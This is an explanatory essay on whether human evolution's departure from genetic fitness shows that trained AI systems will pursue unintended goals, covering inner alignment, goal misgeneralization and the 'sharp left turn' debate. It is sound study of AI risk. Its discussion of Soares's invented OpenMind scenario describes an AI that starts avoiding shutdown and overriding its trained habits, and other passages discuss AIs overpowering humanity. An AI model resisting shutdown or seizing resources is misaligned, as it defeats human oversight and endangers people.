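# Are humans misaligned with inclusive genetic fitness, and what does that show about AI?

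## What do "inclusive genetic fitness" and "inner alignment" mean?

The argument from evolution is used in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Proponents argue that natural selection shaped humans by a single standard, how well they spread their genes, yet humans want many other things, so an AI system may also come to want something other than what its developers trained it for. Critics dispute almost every step. Much of the disagreement is about two technical terms that don't mean quite what a newcomer would guess, "inclusive genetic fitness" from evolutionary biology and "inner alignment" from machine learning.

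### Fitness, and why relatives count

*Thirteen Misunderstandings About Natural Selection* (Al-Shawaf, Zreik and Buss, 2018) explains that natural selection requires three things: the organisms in a population vary, they pass some of that variation on to their offspring, and some reproduce more than others because of how they differ. When all three hold, the variants that lead to more reproduction become more common over generations. Mutation, which supplies new variants, is random, but selection is not, because a variant's effect on reproduction affects whether later generations carry it. Chance and migration also change populations, but only selection produces anything as intricate as a turtle's shell.

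In biology, fitness means reproductive success, which has little to do with health or strength. Al-Shawaf and colleagues give a thought experiment in which one gene lets an animal live to 100 but makes it sterile, while another kills its bearer at 25, after it has had several young. Only the second gene reaches the next generation. In a real but slightly less extreme case, male redback spiders offer themselves to their mates as food, and those that are eaten father about twice as many young as those that escape.

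Fitness is also relative. Suppose half of a population carries one variant and half carries another, and every child inherits its parent's variant. If carriers of the first variant leave 2.2 surviving offspring on average and the rest leave 2.0, the first variant's share rises from 50% to about 52% in one generation and to about 72% in ten. If everyone had twice as many surviving offspring, the population would grow much faster, but the shares would change exactly as before. A species can therefore multiply without any of its variants gaining on the others.

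Until the 1960s, very few mathematical models of selection allowed for a trait that harms its bearer on average. This made some ordinary behaviour hard to explain, such as alarm calls in birds. A bird that gives an alarm call probably makes itself a little easier for the predator to find, while its neighbour benefits. *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (Hamilton, 1964) solved the problem by also counting a trait's effects on its bearer's relatives. Relatives carry copies of the same gene, inherited from shared ancestors, so helping them reproduce can spread the gene just as having offspring does.

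How much the help counts depends on the coefficient of relatedness, r, which is the fraction of an individual's genes that a relative is expected to share through common descent. A parent passes one of its two copies of each gene to each child, so a copy that one full sibling inherits has a 1/2 chance of being in the other. This makes r 1/2 for full siblings, and it is 1/4 for half-siblings, 1/8 for first cousins and 1 for clones.

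Now let an act cost the actor C offspring and bring a relative B extra ones. A fraction r of the benefit goes to copies of the actor's own genes. The remainder goes to other genes, in the proportions in which the population already holds them, so it does not affect which way the frequencies move. A hereditary tendency to perform the act therefore spreads when

rB > C

which biologists know as Hamilton's rule. (Hamilton put it as a ratio: benefit divided by cost must exceed 1/r.) Take a bird that gives up one offspring of its own, so that C = 1, and thereby helps a full sibling raise three more than it otherwise would have, so that B = 3. With r = 1/2, rB comes to 1.5. That is more than 1, and the tendency to help spreads. Had the bird helped a half-sibling instead, rB would be 0.75 and selection would weed the tendency out.

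Inclusive fitness totals these effects for an individual. Hamilton starts with the offspring that the individual raises to adulthood, removes the effects of others' help or harm, and then adds the individual's own effects on its neighbours' offspring, each weighted by r. Say Anna has two children and her sister Beth has three, one of whom survived only because Anna helped, and Beth gives no help in return. Anna's inclusive fitness is 2 + (1/2 × 1) = 2.5, and Beth's is 3 − 1 = 2. People often mistakenly count all of a person's nieces and nephews, including those who would have survived without that person's help. Al-Shawaf and colleagues cite a review of ten social psychology textbooks that found at least one factual error about the theory in every one. Writers on AI usually say "inclusive genetic fitness", while biologists mostly omit "genetic".

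Hamilton proved that, in a model where individuals benefit their neighbours, selection always raises the population's average inclusive fitness. Species that fit the model should evolve so that each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness", though an organism can appear to do this without having fitness as a goal.

An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped past generations reproduce. An animal that executes its adaptations does whatever those traits lead it to do, while an animal that pursued fitness would work out in each situation what would spread its genes, and do that. The human taste for sugar is an example of executing an adaptation. When food was scarce, people who liked sweet things took in more calories and left more descendants, who inherited the liking. Now that fast food is cheap, the same liking leads to obesity and diabetes, yet it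 persists. The entry *adaptation executors* on the discussion forum LessWrong points out that if taste tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. In *The Past Explains the Present*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) make the general point that so far as organisms behave adaptively today, other than by luck, they do so because present conditions resemble past ones in the particular respects their adaptations depend on. Those past conditions are usually called the ancestral environment.

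### Parameters, gradient descent and reward

At the core of a modern AI system is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units. The network's parameters are numbers that determine, among other things, how strongly each unit acts on the next. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Nobody writes out the system's behaviour line by line. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting the parameters using examples.

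The adjustment needs a training objective, a score for how well the system is doing. When a low score is good, engineers call it a loss. Gradient descent, the usual method, calculates for every parameter which way the loss would move if that parameter changed slightly, and then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new θ = old θ − η × ∇L(old θ)

Here θ is the list of all parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η is a small step size. For example, a model with a single parameter w might be trained to turn the input 2 into the output 6 by multiplying it by w. The loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)². At w = 1, the loss is 16 and its slope is −16. With a step size of 0.05, w moves to 1.8 and the loss drops to 5.76. The next step takes w to 2.28, and later steps approach 3. Each step uses only the slope at the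 current value of w.

A language model first learns patterns from enormous quantities of text. Developers then commonly apply reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer or takes an action, a person or a program grades the result with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The grades may reflect human preferences between answers, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of mathematics is correct. The reward is used to calculate changes to the parameters and is not a treat, as the word might suggest. A model can go through all of its training without containing any representation of the reward.

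### Outer and inner alignment

Outer alignment is the match between the training objective and what the developers want. It fails when developers choose the wrong objective. For example, a customer-service system trained to close as many complaints as possible may learn to close them without solving anything. Inner alignment is the match between the training objective and the goals that the trained system ends up with. It can fail even when the objective is flawless, because training scores behaviour only in the situations that come up during training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both can fail together, when developers specify a goal imperfectly and the system also generalizes badly from it.

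Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues set out the two problems in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), with a focus on trained systems that are themselves optimizers. An optimizer, in their sense, searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well by some objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. The person who designed it was the optimizer. Image classifiers generally aren't optimizers either, since training has made them good at classifying without making them search. A network might, however, learn to plan, which means predicting the results of several courses of action and picking the one that does best by some standard. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system a mesa-optimizer (meant as the opposite of "meta-optimizer")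 and its internal standard the mesa-objective. Developers write the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever standard happened to produce good scores during training.

Their example is a maze in which every door is red during training and the system earns a reward for reaching a door. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same score, so the training data cannot distinguish them. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the trained system may still go to the doors, or it may go just as skilfully to the red objects. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe the general case in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Two settings of a network's parameters do equally well in training but differ afterwards, and which one training reaches depends on the network's built-in biases and on accidents such as its random starting values.

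In the strict sense, which Hubinger and colleagues use, inner alignment is a problem about mesa-optimizers. They wrote that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimizers were very poorly understood. The looser usage covers any trained system that can sensibly be said to have a goal, so we can apply it without knowing those conditions.

### Proxies, shifts and misplaced goals

Redness in the maze is a proxy, meaning something that correlated with the standard used in training or selection and that the resulting agent pursues for its own sake. For selection, the neutral term for this standard is the selection criterion, the property that decides which variants a process keeps or strengthens, whether or not anyone intended it. An everyday example of a proxy is a miser's money, which the miser first valued for what it could buy and, after years of that association, wants for itself.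 In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect learned proxies to be easier to learn than the intended objective, either because they rest on simpler features or because they are "denser", meaning they occur more often and so give more frequent feedback.

A proxy does no visible harm while it matches the true goal. The two can diverge under distribution shift, a change from the situations met in training to different ones, as when a driver who learned on dry roads meets ice. Only some shifts matter here. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) identifies them by the share of "distinguishing" situations, where pursuing the proxy gives a clearly worse result than pursuing the true goal. The worrying case is when these situations are very rare in training (their share, α, is close to 0) but make up nearly all of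 later use (their share, β, is close to 1).

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what its developers trained it for. Suppose a sheepdog learned to herd on a farm where the pen was always in the north corner of the field. On a new farm with the pen to the south, it gathers the flock well but drives it north. If the dog instead panicked in the new field and scattered the sheep, that would be what *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls capability misgeneralization. Getting used to the field would help the panicking dog, but it might only make the other dog faster at driving the flock to the wrong corner.

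Telling the two faults apart in an AI system takes care because both produce a low score. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the system's behaviour, one in which it was an agent pursuing some reward and another in which it was a "device" that turned inputs into outputs with no aim. If the reward is low and the agent explanation makes the observed behaviour more probable, they count the case as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning and also require the system to be capable of the intended task in the new situation, which they test by asking whether a little further tuning would bring out that capability. Their definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want to reach it. A system can therefore misgeneralize its goal without being a mesa-optimizer, and the sheepdog counts as a case of goal misgeneralization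 regardless of what it is thinking.

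## What does the argument from evolution claim about AI?

In its short form, the argument moves straight from humans to AI systems without a reason for expecting the two to be alike. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, sets it out that way before attacking it. With the missing step filled in, and with the further conclusions that proponents usually draw, the argument runs:

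1. Natural selection shaped humans by a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans became intelligent enough to understand fitness and plan for it, but they want other things.
3. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respects that produced this result.
4. So a capable AI system will probably want something other than what its training objective rewarded.
5. If such a system is much more powerful than people, it will leave little of what people value.
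6. The difference will stay hidden while the system is weak and appear when its abilities grow quickly.

Lines 1 to 3 are meant to establish line 4. Lines 5 and 6 don't follow from the lines above and need their own support. The argument is about inner alignment, so choosing the training objective more carefully wouldn't answer it.

People who debate the argument often treat four claims as one. The possibility claim is that a selection process can produce an agent whose goals differ from the selection criterion. The probability claim is that such processes usually do. The severity claim is that the difference will be large enough to be disastrous once the agent is powerful. The timing claim is that dangerous goals usually won't become apparent until systems are powerful enough to do damage. Any of the last three could be false while the others were true. If trained systems usually ended up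 with slightly odd but harmless goals, such as a fondness for long answers, the probability claim would hold and the severity claim would fail. If dangerous goals usually became apparent in systems too weak to do damage, the timing claim would fail, and developers would have a chance to fix the problem.

### One example is enough for possibility

A single example is enough to show that something is possible. Humans are such an example for the possibility claim, provided that selection shaped them for fitness and that they want other things.

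*Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay that predates the vocabulary of inner alignment, contrasts humans with hypothetical intelligent agents who care only about fitness. These agents have sex only to reproduce, and they eat because they have reasoned that reproduction requires food. A grandmother looks after her grandchildren until she becomes a net drain on the family, and then kills herself. Discussions of humans and evolution also gave AI researchers the term "optimization daemons" for optimizers that arise inside other optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to replace it with "mesa-optimizers", partly because the older term made the systems sound human.

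Hubinger and colleagues themselves made only modest use of evolution in 2019. Plants, they wrote, aren't trying to achieve anything and only carry out rules of thumb that natural selection has already picked. Human brains also search for ways to reach goals, so people can do things that are new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers. But people don't generally care how common their gene variants are in the population, and when they do something new for their own reasons, the result can be very bad for their fitness. The paper's possible example is deciding not to have children. In a footnote, they called the comparison an "evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and said they didn't expect it to stand up to intense scrutiny. They also wrote that nobody knew whether future AI systems would contain dangerous mesa-optimizers.

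So they commit to the possibility claim and leave the other three open. Even the existence proof is about natural selection, and someone who doubts that gradient descent can produce the same result would reasonably ask for an example in a trained AI system.

### What would make a mismatch probable

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that warns of human extinction from AI, went much further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster. In item 16, on inner alignment, Yudkowsky argues that training an AI on an exact loss function, however hard, doesn't by itself make the AI represent that function internally and keep pursuing it when conditions change. The evidence is what happened "in the only case we know about", human evolution, which produced people who don't pursue fitness. Yudkowsky also sees deep theoretical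 reasons to expect the same result again. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, later used the claim as a chapter title, *You Don't Get What You Train For*, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The chapter addresses the objection that training would remove unwanted goals because they would be a disadvantage, and discusses the differences between gradient descent and natural selection.

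The human case is a single example, so it can't establish that optimization processes usually produce a mismatch. That would take a fair sample of such processes, or a cause of mismatch that they all share. Yudkowsky expects readers to point to differences between evolution and gradient descent, such as the narrower channel through which selection acts. Selection changes DNA, which builds the brain only indirectly, while gradient descent sets each parameter directly, as Hubinger and colleagues had noted. Yudkowsky replies in *AGI Ruin* that humans are the only known case of an optimization process producing general intelligence. That is a good reason to take the human case more seriously than, say, the case of an image classifier, but it doesn't tell us how often such processes produce a mismatch. The claim is also dated, since researchers can now experiment on AI systems that plan and reason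 across many subjects.

The remaining possibility is that natural selection and gradient descent share a fault. One part of the proposed mechanism is meant to explain why training would produce planners at all, and the other why their goals would be wrong.

For the first part, Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose a system will meet N situations, each of which calls for completely different behaviour. Training can do a total amount of optimization P, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates still in the running. It can spend all of P on preparing ready-made responses. Or it can spend part of P, written f(x), on building a system that does x bits of searching for itself in whatever situation it meets. The optimization that goes into each situation is then

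(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and building a planner that can do 10 bits of its own searching uses 500 of them. With 10 situations, ready-made responses get 100 bits each, while the planner gets 50 + 10 = 60, so ready-made responses do better. With 1,000 situations, ready-made responses get only 1 bit each, while the planner gets 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. The advantage of planning therefore grows as the world becomes more varied, and Hubinger and colleagues use this to explain why plants behave simply and humans don't. This is a reason to expect planning in AI systems trained on very many different tasks, but it doesn't indicate what they will plan for.

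The second part comes from Yudkowsky, who contrasts beliefs with goals. An agent with a false belief makes wrong predictions and does worse, so training corrects the belief. A wrong goal may not reduce the agent's reward, as in the mazes with red doors. A system that misjudged where the corridors led would earn less reward whether it sought doors or red things, so training would correct the mistake. But nothing in those mazes would turn a seeker of red things into a seeker of doors. Soares makes the same point in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), arguing that many kinds of training pull a system towards the same accurate and useful ways of thinking, while what the system uses them for is a "free parameter".

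This explains how a wrong goal could survive training. But the right goal would survive too, so the argument needs another premise to show that wrong goals are the usual result. Yudkowsky supplies one by asserting that alignment has no simple core that gradient descent would find more easily than selection could have found "want inclusive genetic fitness" in ancestral humans. Much of the probability claim depends on that assertion. If the goals developers intend are often among the easiest for a network to learn, the same mechanism could operate and mostly do no harm.

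### Why a mismatch might be disastrous

Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about catastrophe rather than small imperfections. Both would call an AI system safe if it had less than an even chance of killing a billion people. Yudkowsky gets from a mismatch to that kind of harm with three premises that don't depend on human evolution. A system can be highly intelligent in the service of almost any goal, such as making paperclips. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. A sufficiently intelligent system could overpower humanity. Someone could accept everything about humans and fitness and still reject the claim that a mismatch would be catastrophic, by rejecting any of these premises.

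In a separate 2022 essay, Soares also tried to reach this conclusion from the human case itself. People value something close to fitness, since most love their children and many badly want to have them. An optimist might therefore hope for an AI that cares about human good in a similar way, alongside some stranger interests. Soares replies that if an AI valued human good only as humans value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. A parent would still love a child whose body was somehow replaced with a silicon one that had no genes, though this would do nothing for the parent's genetic fitness. Soares argues that related goals agree in ordinary conditions but diverge at the extremes, where the best possible outcome for a goal often lies.

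A city park shows how this can happen. Suppose that visitors' enjoyment of a park with t trees is t × (800 − t), because trees are pleasant until they crowd out the lawns and paths. If a city's parks all have between 50 and 300 trees, the parks with more trees are always more enjoyable. A park with 100 trees scores 70,000 and one with 300 scores 150,000. While the budget is small, a manager who cares only about the number of trees will act just like one who cares about visitors, since both will plant more. But if the first manager gets enough money for 800 trees, the score will fall to zero, because the manager can now maximize the same goal as before.

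Not every goal behaves like this, however, and the severity claim depends on which kind an AI would have. An AI might value both human good and something else. If each extra unit of resources adds as much value as the last, the AI will put everything into whichever of the two adds more value per unit, even if the difference is slight, and human good may get nothing. If each extra unit adds less than the last, the AI will divide its resources. For example, if total value is the square root of the resources given to human good plus three times the square root of the resources given to the other thing, the best division gives human good a tenth, which might be a great deal if the AI is very powerful.

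Critics also object that Soares pictures an unopposed maximizer in an empty universe. They argue that a real AI would have limited computing power, which might force it to work through subgoals much like ours, and that it would deal with other intelligent beings who treat it better if they can trust it. Similar pressures, they say, helped make humans honest and cooperative. Soares considers this wishful thinking about where human kindness came from, but leaves the argument for another time. Soares also grants that severity is more open to dispute than whether people pursue fitness.

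### Why it might appear late

Yudkowsky makes the timing claim in item 15 of *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky argues that human behaviour still served fitness when farming arrived, roughly 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human abilities. It diverged from fitness later, when technology, including contraception, advanced too quickly for selection to respond. People also began to reflect more on themselves and to learn more of their behaviour from culture, so many of the conditions that had kept them aligned with fitness failed together. Yudkowsky expects a sharp gain in AI abilities to have the same effect.

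Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, points out that humans caused the distribution shift themselves. They worked out new ideas, kept the ones that held up and built on them, and so ended up with ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control among their options. Their ways of learning still worked in the new conditions, but the old link between their desires and fitness did not. If this is right, testers can't simply wait for the outside world to change, because growing ability itself creates the new situations. Byrnes goes on to argue, however, that human evolution is not a great analogy for AI training.

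Soares gave the scenario its usual name, the "sharp left turn". The AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page defines it as a scenario in which an AI's capabilities generalize across many domains while the alignment properties it had at earlier stages do not. In Soares's account, this can happen without the AI rewriting itself. Humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains, and an AI would need only the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack.

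Soares illustrates the danger with an invented company called OpenMind. It trains its systems in games and simulations to pursue goals described in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to refrain from strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft. The systems also learn to answer moral questions correctly, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes able to plan well in situations far outside its training. It starts to avoid being shut down, because a shutdown would interfere with almost any goal it might have. Its earlier good behaviour came from habits, which its planning now overrides.

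This makes the timing claim hard to test. If it is true, good behaviour in present systems is weak evidence about later ones, and Soares admits that sceptics may stay sceptical until it is too late. Soares says the prediction could change with a technical understanding of intelligence, or if AI passed certain thresholds of ability with no sharp left turn, though Soares can't specify the thresholds in advance. It is disputed whether human history followed Yudkowsky's chronology at all, and the claim also depends on AI's abilities growing faster than developers can notice and correct its goals.

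### A weak reading and a strong one

Sotala distinguished two versions of the argument in response to a reader who defended it in the comments under Sotala's post. In the weak version, the purpose for which a process produced some behaviour does not constrain that behaviour afterwards, so developers who train an AI to do X in one setting have no particular reason to expect it to keep doing X when the setting changes enough. In the strong version, they have good reason to expect it to depart so far from X as to be practically unrecognizable. Sotala accepts the weak version but rejects the strong one, which many statements of the argument seemed to Sotala to imply.

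The critic answered that the weak reading is the whole argument and is enough. Some drives, such as the one behind breathing, largely dictate behaviour. Others, such as curiosity or the fear of death, leave the method to the individual's reasoning, so the same drive can produce completely different actions when the facts change. People had always feared disease but for most of history could do little about it. Then, within a very short time, they eradicated smallpox. Likewise, an AI whose only drive has always been to fill the world with tiny metal squiggles might please people for as long as they can switch it off, then act completely differently once they can't, even though its drive hasn't changed.

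Sotala replied that people in the distant past would have understood the wish to end a disease and might have cheered the doctors on. If an AI's drives carried over to new situations in that way, people would generally be happy with the result. The reply works against the smallpox example, where the drive was a familiar human one from the start, but not against the squiggles, where the critic assumes an alien drive. The probability claim was supposed to settle whether training tends to produce such drives.

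The weak reading gives developers no grounds for predicting a catastrophe. It may still be enough for the critic's purposes, because engineers with no particular reason to think a bridge will hold shouldn't open it to traffic, even if they can't show that it will fall.

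## Do people want genetic fitness, and why did selection not make them want it?

The argument from evolution assumes that people want something other than their own genetic fitness. This could mean only that people don't maximize fitness, since they regularly give up some of it for other things, or it could mean that they hardly care about fitness or anything close to it. The evidence for the weaker claim is very strong, but most people want children, which counts against the stronger one.

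### Offers that a fitness maximizer would accept

Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, tests the weaker statement with three imaginary offers. In the first, a surgeon proposes to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a reasoning module. That enjoyment presumably once led people to settle in safe places with plenty of food, and the module would do the same job better. In case loving art helps you attract mates, the surgeon will also make you just attractive enough to cancel the loss. The second offer is the gene-free silicon body for your children, which a fitness maximizer would regard as a near-total loss. In the third, someone offers to kill you now and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. A pure fitness maximizer would consider this close to the best possible outcome, yet Soares expects readers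 to find it abhorrent.

*Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, an essay its author has since disowned, objected that people turn down the first offer because they distrust brain surgery. It argued that most people would accept a similar change if it came as a pill that made the healthiest foods taste best, and that most single people would agree to meet a perfect partner who had a rare condition and would die in convulsions if exposed to fine art. The criticism of the surgery example is fair, but people may take the food pill for reasons unrelated to descendants. One commenter would have taken it to lose weight and live longer, and hadn't thought about having more children. Soares's third offer separates the motives better because all of the benefit goes to the person's genes, and the essay's author turned that one down too.

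The silicon children are harder to interpret. A commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that human history fits selection for copies of DNA and selection for copies of the same information in any material equally well. By the second standard, a silicon child might count as a success.

All these cases depend on guesses about what people would say, but sperm donation is a real offer, and most men ignore it. In a comment under Sotala's post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern noted that some donors have hundreds of children and are special only in their unusual urge to have many. A man with two children who fathers 200 more by donation has multiplied his offspring by 101. Another commenter estimated that a donation arranged over the internet costs about $125, mostly for overnight shipping, and has about a 10% chance of pregnancy per cycle. That is roughly $1,250 per pregnancy, or $125,000 for a hundred,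 and the recipients often pay for the shipping.

Sotala answered that the ancestral environment contained no sperm banks, so selection never favoured donating to them, and nothing more needs explaining. This explains why men lack an urge to donate, but it also implies that they don't want fitness itself. A man who did wouldn't need a special urge. He would donate as soon as he heard of sperm banks, much as someone who wants money will take up a new way of making it.

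Jonathan Meijer, a Dutchman who began donating sperm in 2007, is one of the few men who have done so on a large scale. Dutch guidelines allow a donor 25 children in 12 families, and the judges put Meijer's total at between 550 and 600, according to Inquirer.net's report of the ruling (2023). He donated through Dutch clinics, internet forums and a Danish clinic that sent his sperm to private addresses in several countries. DW's *Dutch court orders sperm donor to stop after 550 children* (2023) reports that the court found he had deliberately misinformed parents about the numbers. His lawyer said he only wanted to help couples who couldn't otherwise conceive. A defence lawyer's account deserves some caution, but we can't infer from the number of children alone whether a donor wants descendants, wants to help, or wants something else.

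Men can also have a great many children without wanting them. *Ethical sperm donation*, an essay on Gwern's website, quotes the founder of a registry for donor families, who has met men shocked to discover that they had fathered more than 200 children. A man who wanted genetic fitness would have kept track of how many children he had. Fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm on patients seem more likely to have wanted it. But a commenter under the disowned essay knew of none who had spent money on having more children, although a doctor's lifetime savings could pay for a dozen surrogate mothers.

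### The wish for children

People do care about reproduction, however. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* gives the example of couples who use in vitro fertilization, a costly and unpleasant procedure with none of the pleasure of sex. These couples are using their intelligence to directly pursue something close to what selection favoured. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 22% of the people polled neither had children nor wanted them, so the other 78% either had children or wanted them.

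Some powerful men have gone much further. Moulay Ismail, who ruled Morocco from 1672 to 1727, supposedly had 888 children, and Oberzaucher and Grammer (2014) calculated in *The Case of Moulay Ismael* that one man could have fathered children on that scale. But a ruler might keep a harem for sex and status without caring much how many children he had. Sex can't be the motive for surrogacy. Marsden (2026), in *The Chinese trend of buying babies abroad*, describes elite Chinese men who pay for large numbers of children. One billionaire, Xu Bo, reportedly has 300 (CNN Indonesia, 2026), and the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews (2026) reported that he hoped to build a business empire through a marriage alliance with Elon Musk's family. Descendants clearly matter in such a plan, but so do wealth and position. Such plans are also rare. Most billionaires could afford hundreds of surrogate children but spend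 their money on other things.

Sotala explains small families differently. In this account, selection gave people many desires, such as for sex, children and art, and a complicated way of weighing them that responds to circumstances. Children are a burden to foragers, who have small families, and an asset to farmers, who have large ones. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that growing wealth is returning people to forager habits. If so, a couple who stop at one child may be weighing children against other goods the same way their ancestors did.

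Sotala uses the same account against the claim that contraception broke the link between human desires and fitness. Sex was never enough to produce descendants, because children die without years of care. Some foragers without modern contraceptives limited their families by killing or neglecting newborns. Children survived because adults wanted to raise them, and contraception doesn't remove that desire.

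Gwern objected that infanticide is no substitute for contraception, because a woman who gives up a newborn has already gone through a pregnancy, which is dangerous and takes a great deal of energy. Another commenter thought this overstated the danger, citing a German midwife who recorded one maternal death in 350 births. Even at that rate, a woman who gives birth eight times has about a 2% chance of dying from childbirth. A third commenter doubted that one of Sotala's examples, which implied that parents killed 54 of 141 children, was typical of ancient societies. Sotala replied that he had never meant to present the two methods as equivalent.

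The same inherited way of weighing children against other goods may raise fitness in one setting and lower it in another. Suppose a forager mother has a two-year-old and a newborn, and food is so short that each has only a 40% chance of surviving if she tries to raise both. She can expect 0.8 surviving children. If giving up the newborn raises the older child's chance to 90%, she can expect 0.9, and she will be able to have another baby sooner. A prosperous couple today can expect their first two children to survive whether or not they have a third, so if they stop at two, they can expect nearly one fewer surviving child. Both families may be weighing children against other goods in the same inherited way, but only the first gains fitness by it. So Sotala could be right that people still follow an evolved weighing, even if they have stopped doing what fitness requires.

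The wish for children therefore looks like a proxy too, although a much closer one than a taste for sugar. Unlike fitness, it has a limit, since few parents of three would rather have thirty, even if someone else paid. It also extends to adopted children, who usually do almost nothing to spread an adoptive parent's genes. And it can appear at a particular moment. The disowned essay describes how, during a first pregnancy, personal needs began to feel secondary to those of the family line. The author had experienced this as wanting genetic fitness. A commenter replied that someone who wanted fitness would already have felt the same way about cousins and their children, in proportion to relatedness. A feeling that pregnancy triggers is more likely to be an evolved love of one's own children. The reply is convincing, since learning that you are pregnant would not change a fitness maximizer's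 reasons for caring about relatives.

### Why selection favours proxies

Nobody seems to want fitness above everything else, which is strange if wanting it would have been so useful. Two commenters under Sotala's post explained this differently. One said that a mutation that made people care directly about fitness without damaging their other abilities would have spread quickly, but was practically impossible. The other said that people who consciously pursued fitness would have done worse for most of human evolution, because working out what serves fitness takes effort and goes wrong too often. Formal models from economics and computer science mostly support the second explanation.

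Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, asks why evolution would give an animal values instead of a fixed list of instructions. (A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how strongly an individual prefers it.) In the model, individuals choose between gambles whose odds they have to learn, and the prizes are familiar kinds of outcome, such as food. Over many generations, selection can fit the value of each kind of outcome to the number of offspring it tends to bring, but it can't specify in advance which action will lead to which outcome, because that varies between places and lifetimes. The best design is therefore for genes to fix the values and for the individual to learn the odds.

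A made-up example shows why selection might make an animal value food instead of offspring. Suppose that a day with a full meal adds 0.03 to an animal's expected number of offspring, a day with a small meal adds 0.01, and a day with no food adds nothing. In the east valley, the animal finds a full meal on 20% of days and no food on the rest. In the west valley, it finds a full meal on 10% of days and a small one on 50%. The west is better because it adds 0.008 expected offspring a day, compared with 0.006 in the east. An animal that enjoys full meals three times as much as small ones averages 0.8 units of enjoyment a day in the west and 0.6 in the east, so it will come to prefer the west without knowing anything about reproduction. By a common statistical standard (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), it needs about 430 days in each valley to tell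 them apart. An animal that valued only offspring and had to learn from births would need about 27,000 days, or 75 years, in each valley.

A more intelligent animal could reason about the connection between food and offspring instead of waiting for births. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, Evolution and Utility*, ask why people still value things that are only steps towards having descendants. In their model, an agent that perfectly understood the causes and probabilities in its world would need to value only descendants. Real agents start with a faulty understanding, so selection can improve their choices by attaching value to the intermediate steps, which makes up for predictable errors.

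An ancestor might want fitness but underestimate the value of food. Suppose a meal is worth 3 units of fitness, but the ancestor believes it is worth 1. If getting the food involves bee stings that reduce fitness by 2 units, eating is worthwhile (3 − 2 = 1), but the ancestor calculates 1 − 2 = −1. An inborn pleasure in eating, worth 2 units, corrects the mistake. The ancestor can still use local knowledge. If there is also a leopard nearby and the total danger comes to 4 units, the sum is 1 + 2 − 4 = −1, and the ancestor rightly stays away. A well-fed descendant who has read a book on nutrition might correctly believe that a slice of cake would reduce fitness by 1 unit. The pleasure still adds 2 units, even though there is no longer an error to correct, so the descendant eats the cake.

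Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) studied a similar problem by simulation in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* A fitness function scored an agent's whole life, while a separate reward function inside the agent guided its learning from moment to moment. The researchers searched a large set of possible reward functions for the one whose agents achieved the highest average fitness.

In one of their examples, usually called the hungry-thirsty domain, an agent lives on a small grid partly divided by walls, with food in one corner and water in another. It can move, eat or drink. Its fitness goes up by one point for every step on which it isn't hungry. Thirst doesn't affect fitness directly, but the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Eating relieves hunger for one step, and after a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 10% on each step. The agent can tell where it is and whether it is hungry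 or thirsty, but it must learn everything else by trial and error.

If the reward copies the fitness function, so that the agent is rewarded whenever it isn't hungry, a new agent learns very slowly. Drinking alone brings no reward. The agent has to drink, reach the food before thirst returns, and eat. If it walked straight there in ten steps, it would arrive without thirst 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10). But a new agent doesn't know the way, and if it wandered for 100 steps, it would avoid thirst the whole time only about once in 38,000 attempts. Even after a lucky meal, the learning algorithm needs many repetitions to carry the credit back along the route to the drink that made the meal possible.

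Now suppose the reward function also includes a small penalty for being thirsty. The agent gets useful feedback from its first drink and soon learns the way to the water. It then spends more of its life able to eat, so it is more likely to learn that eating is rewarded. If the penalty were too large compared with the reward for eating, the agent would stay by the water. Singh and colleagues found that the best reward functions depended on thirst, and that agents with these rewards achieved higher fitness than agents whose reward was fitness itself.

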